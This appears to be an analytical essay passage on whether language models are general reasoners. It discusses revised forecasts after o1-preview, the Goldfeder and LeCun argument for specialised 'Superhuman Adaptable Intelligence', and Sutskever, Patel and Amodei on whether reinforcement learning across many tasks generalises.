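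*LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) revised the separate probabilities its author had given for these routes five months earlier. "Hybrid" systems combine a language model with other software. The ARC threshold was 85%.

| Forecast | June 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models improve at block problems and ARC as they scale | 75% | 100% |
| Models on their own reach the ARC threshold before hybrids | 10% | 20% |
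| GPT-5 or Claude 4 reaches it with Python and a simple loop | 60% | 75% |
| GPT-6 or Claude 5 does so | 75% | 90% |
| The current architecture, with scaffolds and tools, can do original AI research | 65% | 80% |

The main reason for the revisions was o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems, compared with 57.6% for the best earlier model. On the disguised version it solved 52.8%, compared with at most 4.3% for earlier models. The scheduling evidence had also weakened, because a reader found many errors in the benchmark.

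The author treated these results as support for scaling, but o1-preview was probably not a scaled-up model in the usual sense. OpenAI had used RL to train it to reason at length, most likely starting from a model like GPT-4o, and the new model used much more computation per answer. The question in the original essay covered only scaling and scaffolds. The essay described RL from human feedback as unlikely to help with fundamental reasoning problems and other fine-tuning as too vague to evaluate. The forecast had therefore largely left out the route that produced the breakthrough.

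The jump from almost nothing to 52.8% on disguised problems is good evidence against the claim that models only recognise familiar wording. It is weaker evidence of general reasoning, because these are all planning problems of one type. The ARC forecasts have also become less informative. Developers may have trained their models on many similar puzzles, so even a score above 85% would not settle whether a model can reason in novel situations.

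The later note *General Reasoning in LLMs* treats the question as answered. It gives an 85% chance that language models will contribute meaningfully to AI research, and an 80% chance that they will do most cognitive tasks as well as most people. Both estimates assume that developers do not run out of data or computing power, so a slowdown caused by a shortage of either would not refute them. If models with plenty of both kept failing at new kinds of problems that people find easy, that would count against the note's view.

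### The case for specialisation

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that generality is the wrong goal. One coauthor is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who has long doubted that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. In their view, even humans are not general, but people seem so to themselves because they notice the tasks they can do and overlook the rest. Magnus Carlsen is a great chess player by human standards, but ordinary chess programs play far better.

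Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already objected to this argument. He holds that a brain is general in the sense that a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a fair reply to an argument from universality, but most mathematically possible problems interest no one, and a system that could do everything people do would be general by any practical standard.

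Goldfeder and colleagues propose a goal they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), meaning AI that could learn to outperform people at any human task and learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. This measure is close to Chollet's account of intelligence, although they object to his calling human intelligence general, even in a limited sense.

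They argue for specialisation partly because resources are finite. A system that divides a fixed amount of energy among more tasks has less for each, and training on one task can interfere with another. They cite AlphaFold as an example of what concentrating on one problem can achieve. However, dividing resources is a disadvantage only if the tasks have little in common. Michaud and colleagues' networks learned their composite task only when they were also trained on the simpler tasks, so broader training helped.

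The comparisons of specialised and general systems give mixed support to Goldfeder and colleagues' claim. Specialists have a clear advantage in fields like protein structure, but the general model GLM-5.2 beat NVIDIA's specialised programming models on single attempts. If one general system outperformed the best specialists in many fields with similar resources, that would be evidence against the claim. But Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a general system could match a specialist by developing specialised parts internally, and they give the example of models that send different inputs to different parameters. This makes their claim hard to refute, because almost any successful general model could turn out to have specialised parts.

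They also doubt that predicting one token at a time is a good basis for long tasks. Citing a lecture by LeCun, they argue that even rare errors compound until a long answer is almost certain to go wrong. This argument depends on every error being permanent, but a reasoning model can correct its mistakes. In AISI's tests, several models continued to improve with budgets of millions of tokens, which would be very unlikely if a single wrong token ruined the answer.

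Goldfeder and colleagues favour world models as an alternative. These models predict how a situation will change, so a system can plan by simulating its actions. They would predict a compact description of the situation instead of every pixel or word. Comparing how quickly world models and language models learn the same unfamiliar tasks, with equal data and compute, would test this preference.

Goldfeder and colleagues are enthusiastic about specialisation, but they do not expect narrow systems to become general through additions. They want systems to first acquire generic knowledge through self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from the structure of unlabelled data. Language models also acquire their broad knowledge this way.

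### Reinforcement learning on many tasks

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks current training gives models skills that generalise poorly. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2025), he compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with another who does nearly as well after 100. He said the second would probably have the better career, and that language models resemble the first because developers collect every contest problem they can find, generate more, and train on them all.

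Sutskever suspects that developers also take inspiration from public tests when they choose tasks for RL, perhaps without meaning to. This could explain why models do well on benchmarks yet make strange mistakes in ordinary use. In his example, a model asked to fix a bug introduces a second one, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second.

He doesn't think evolution fully explains why people learn better. It might have prepared them for seeing and moving, but they also learn mathematics and programming from little data, which did not exist for most of human history. He infers that a better learning method must exist, and says he has ideas about it that he cannot discuss publicly, so outsiders cannot test them.

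One coding model in Hu and colleagues' study fits Sutskever's analogy, because it improved greatly at coding but got worse elsewhere. Several other models fit it less well, since mathematics training also improved them at logic puzzles or science questions, though usually by less than at mathematics.

Patel (2025) presents the same concern as a dilemma in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies pay for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not close if they won't. He gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether dots on a slide are macrophages, a type of immune cell. Developers could train a model to do this, but they could not afford a separate training process for every small task in every laboratory.

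Patel's dilemma is weaker than it looks. He concedes that it makes more sense to teach common tools once than to have every copy of a model learn them separately. Companies may also want products to sell now, whatever they expect in a few years. His example is still good, because most jobs involve many small tasks that nobody else does in quite the same way.

Patel expects AI's ability to learn on the job to improve gradually and reach human level in another 5 to 10 years, and he expects AGI in the next decade or two. A model that could learn to recognise one laboratory's macrophages from a few spoken corrections, and then learn the next task as easily, would be strong evidence against his view of current systems.

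Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more optimistic about reinforcement learning. In a 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that models could not be general if they needed tasks with checkable answers. Amodei replied that Anthropic sees plenty of generalisation beyond such tasks, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026). The commentary mostly agrees, but adds that models often do less well outside the kinds of task they trained on.

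According to two unofficial summaries of the interview, by Summify and in *Scaling Hypothesis Holds Across Pre-Training and RL*, Amodei compared RL to the early history of pretraining, when models trained on a narrow range of text generalised poorly and GPT-2, trained on much more varied text, did better. He likewise expects a wide range of RL tasks to produce skills that extend beyond those tasks. On this view, developers build an environment for an office program partly to add variety, and do not need one for every program.

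This would answer Patel's dilemma, because preparing models for many tasks could be how they become able to learn new ones. But RL may not follow the same pattern, because web text covered an enormous range of subjects without anyone having to list them, whereas developers have to choose or generate RL tasks. Amodei also leads a company that sells models trained this way, just as Sutskever's company has a stake in finding a different method.

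OpenAI has expressed a similar hope about its own work. In an announcement quoted by a commenter on Redwood Research's blog, it described its 2025 olympiad model as a language model, not a specialised system for formal mathematics. It also called the model part of its "main push towards general intelligence", which is a goal rather than a result.

*RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all on GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of progress came from RL and other training after pretraining. That would be better evidence that further training can add a great deal to a broadly trained model, but RL on this scale may be very different from ordinary fine-tuning. Sutskever has heard second-hand that companies now use more compute for RL than for pretraining.

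An experiment could help decide between Amodei and the sceptics. Researchers would use RL to train copies of one base model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, with the same total compute for each, and test every copy on kinds of task that none had practised. If Amodei is right, the copies with more varied training should do better on the new tasks and learn them from fewer examples. If variety improved only the tasks in the training set, that would support Sutskever and Patel.
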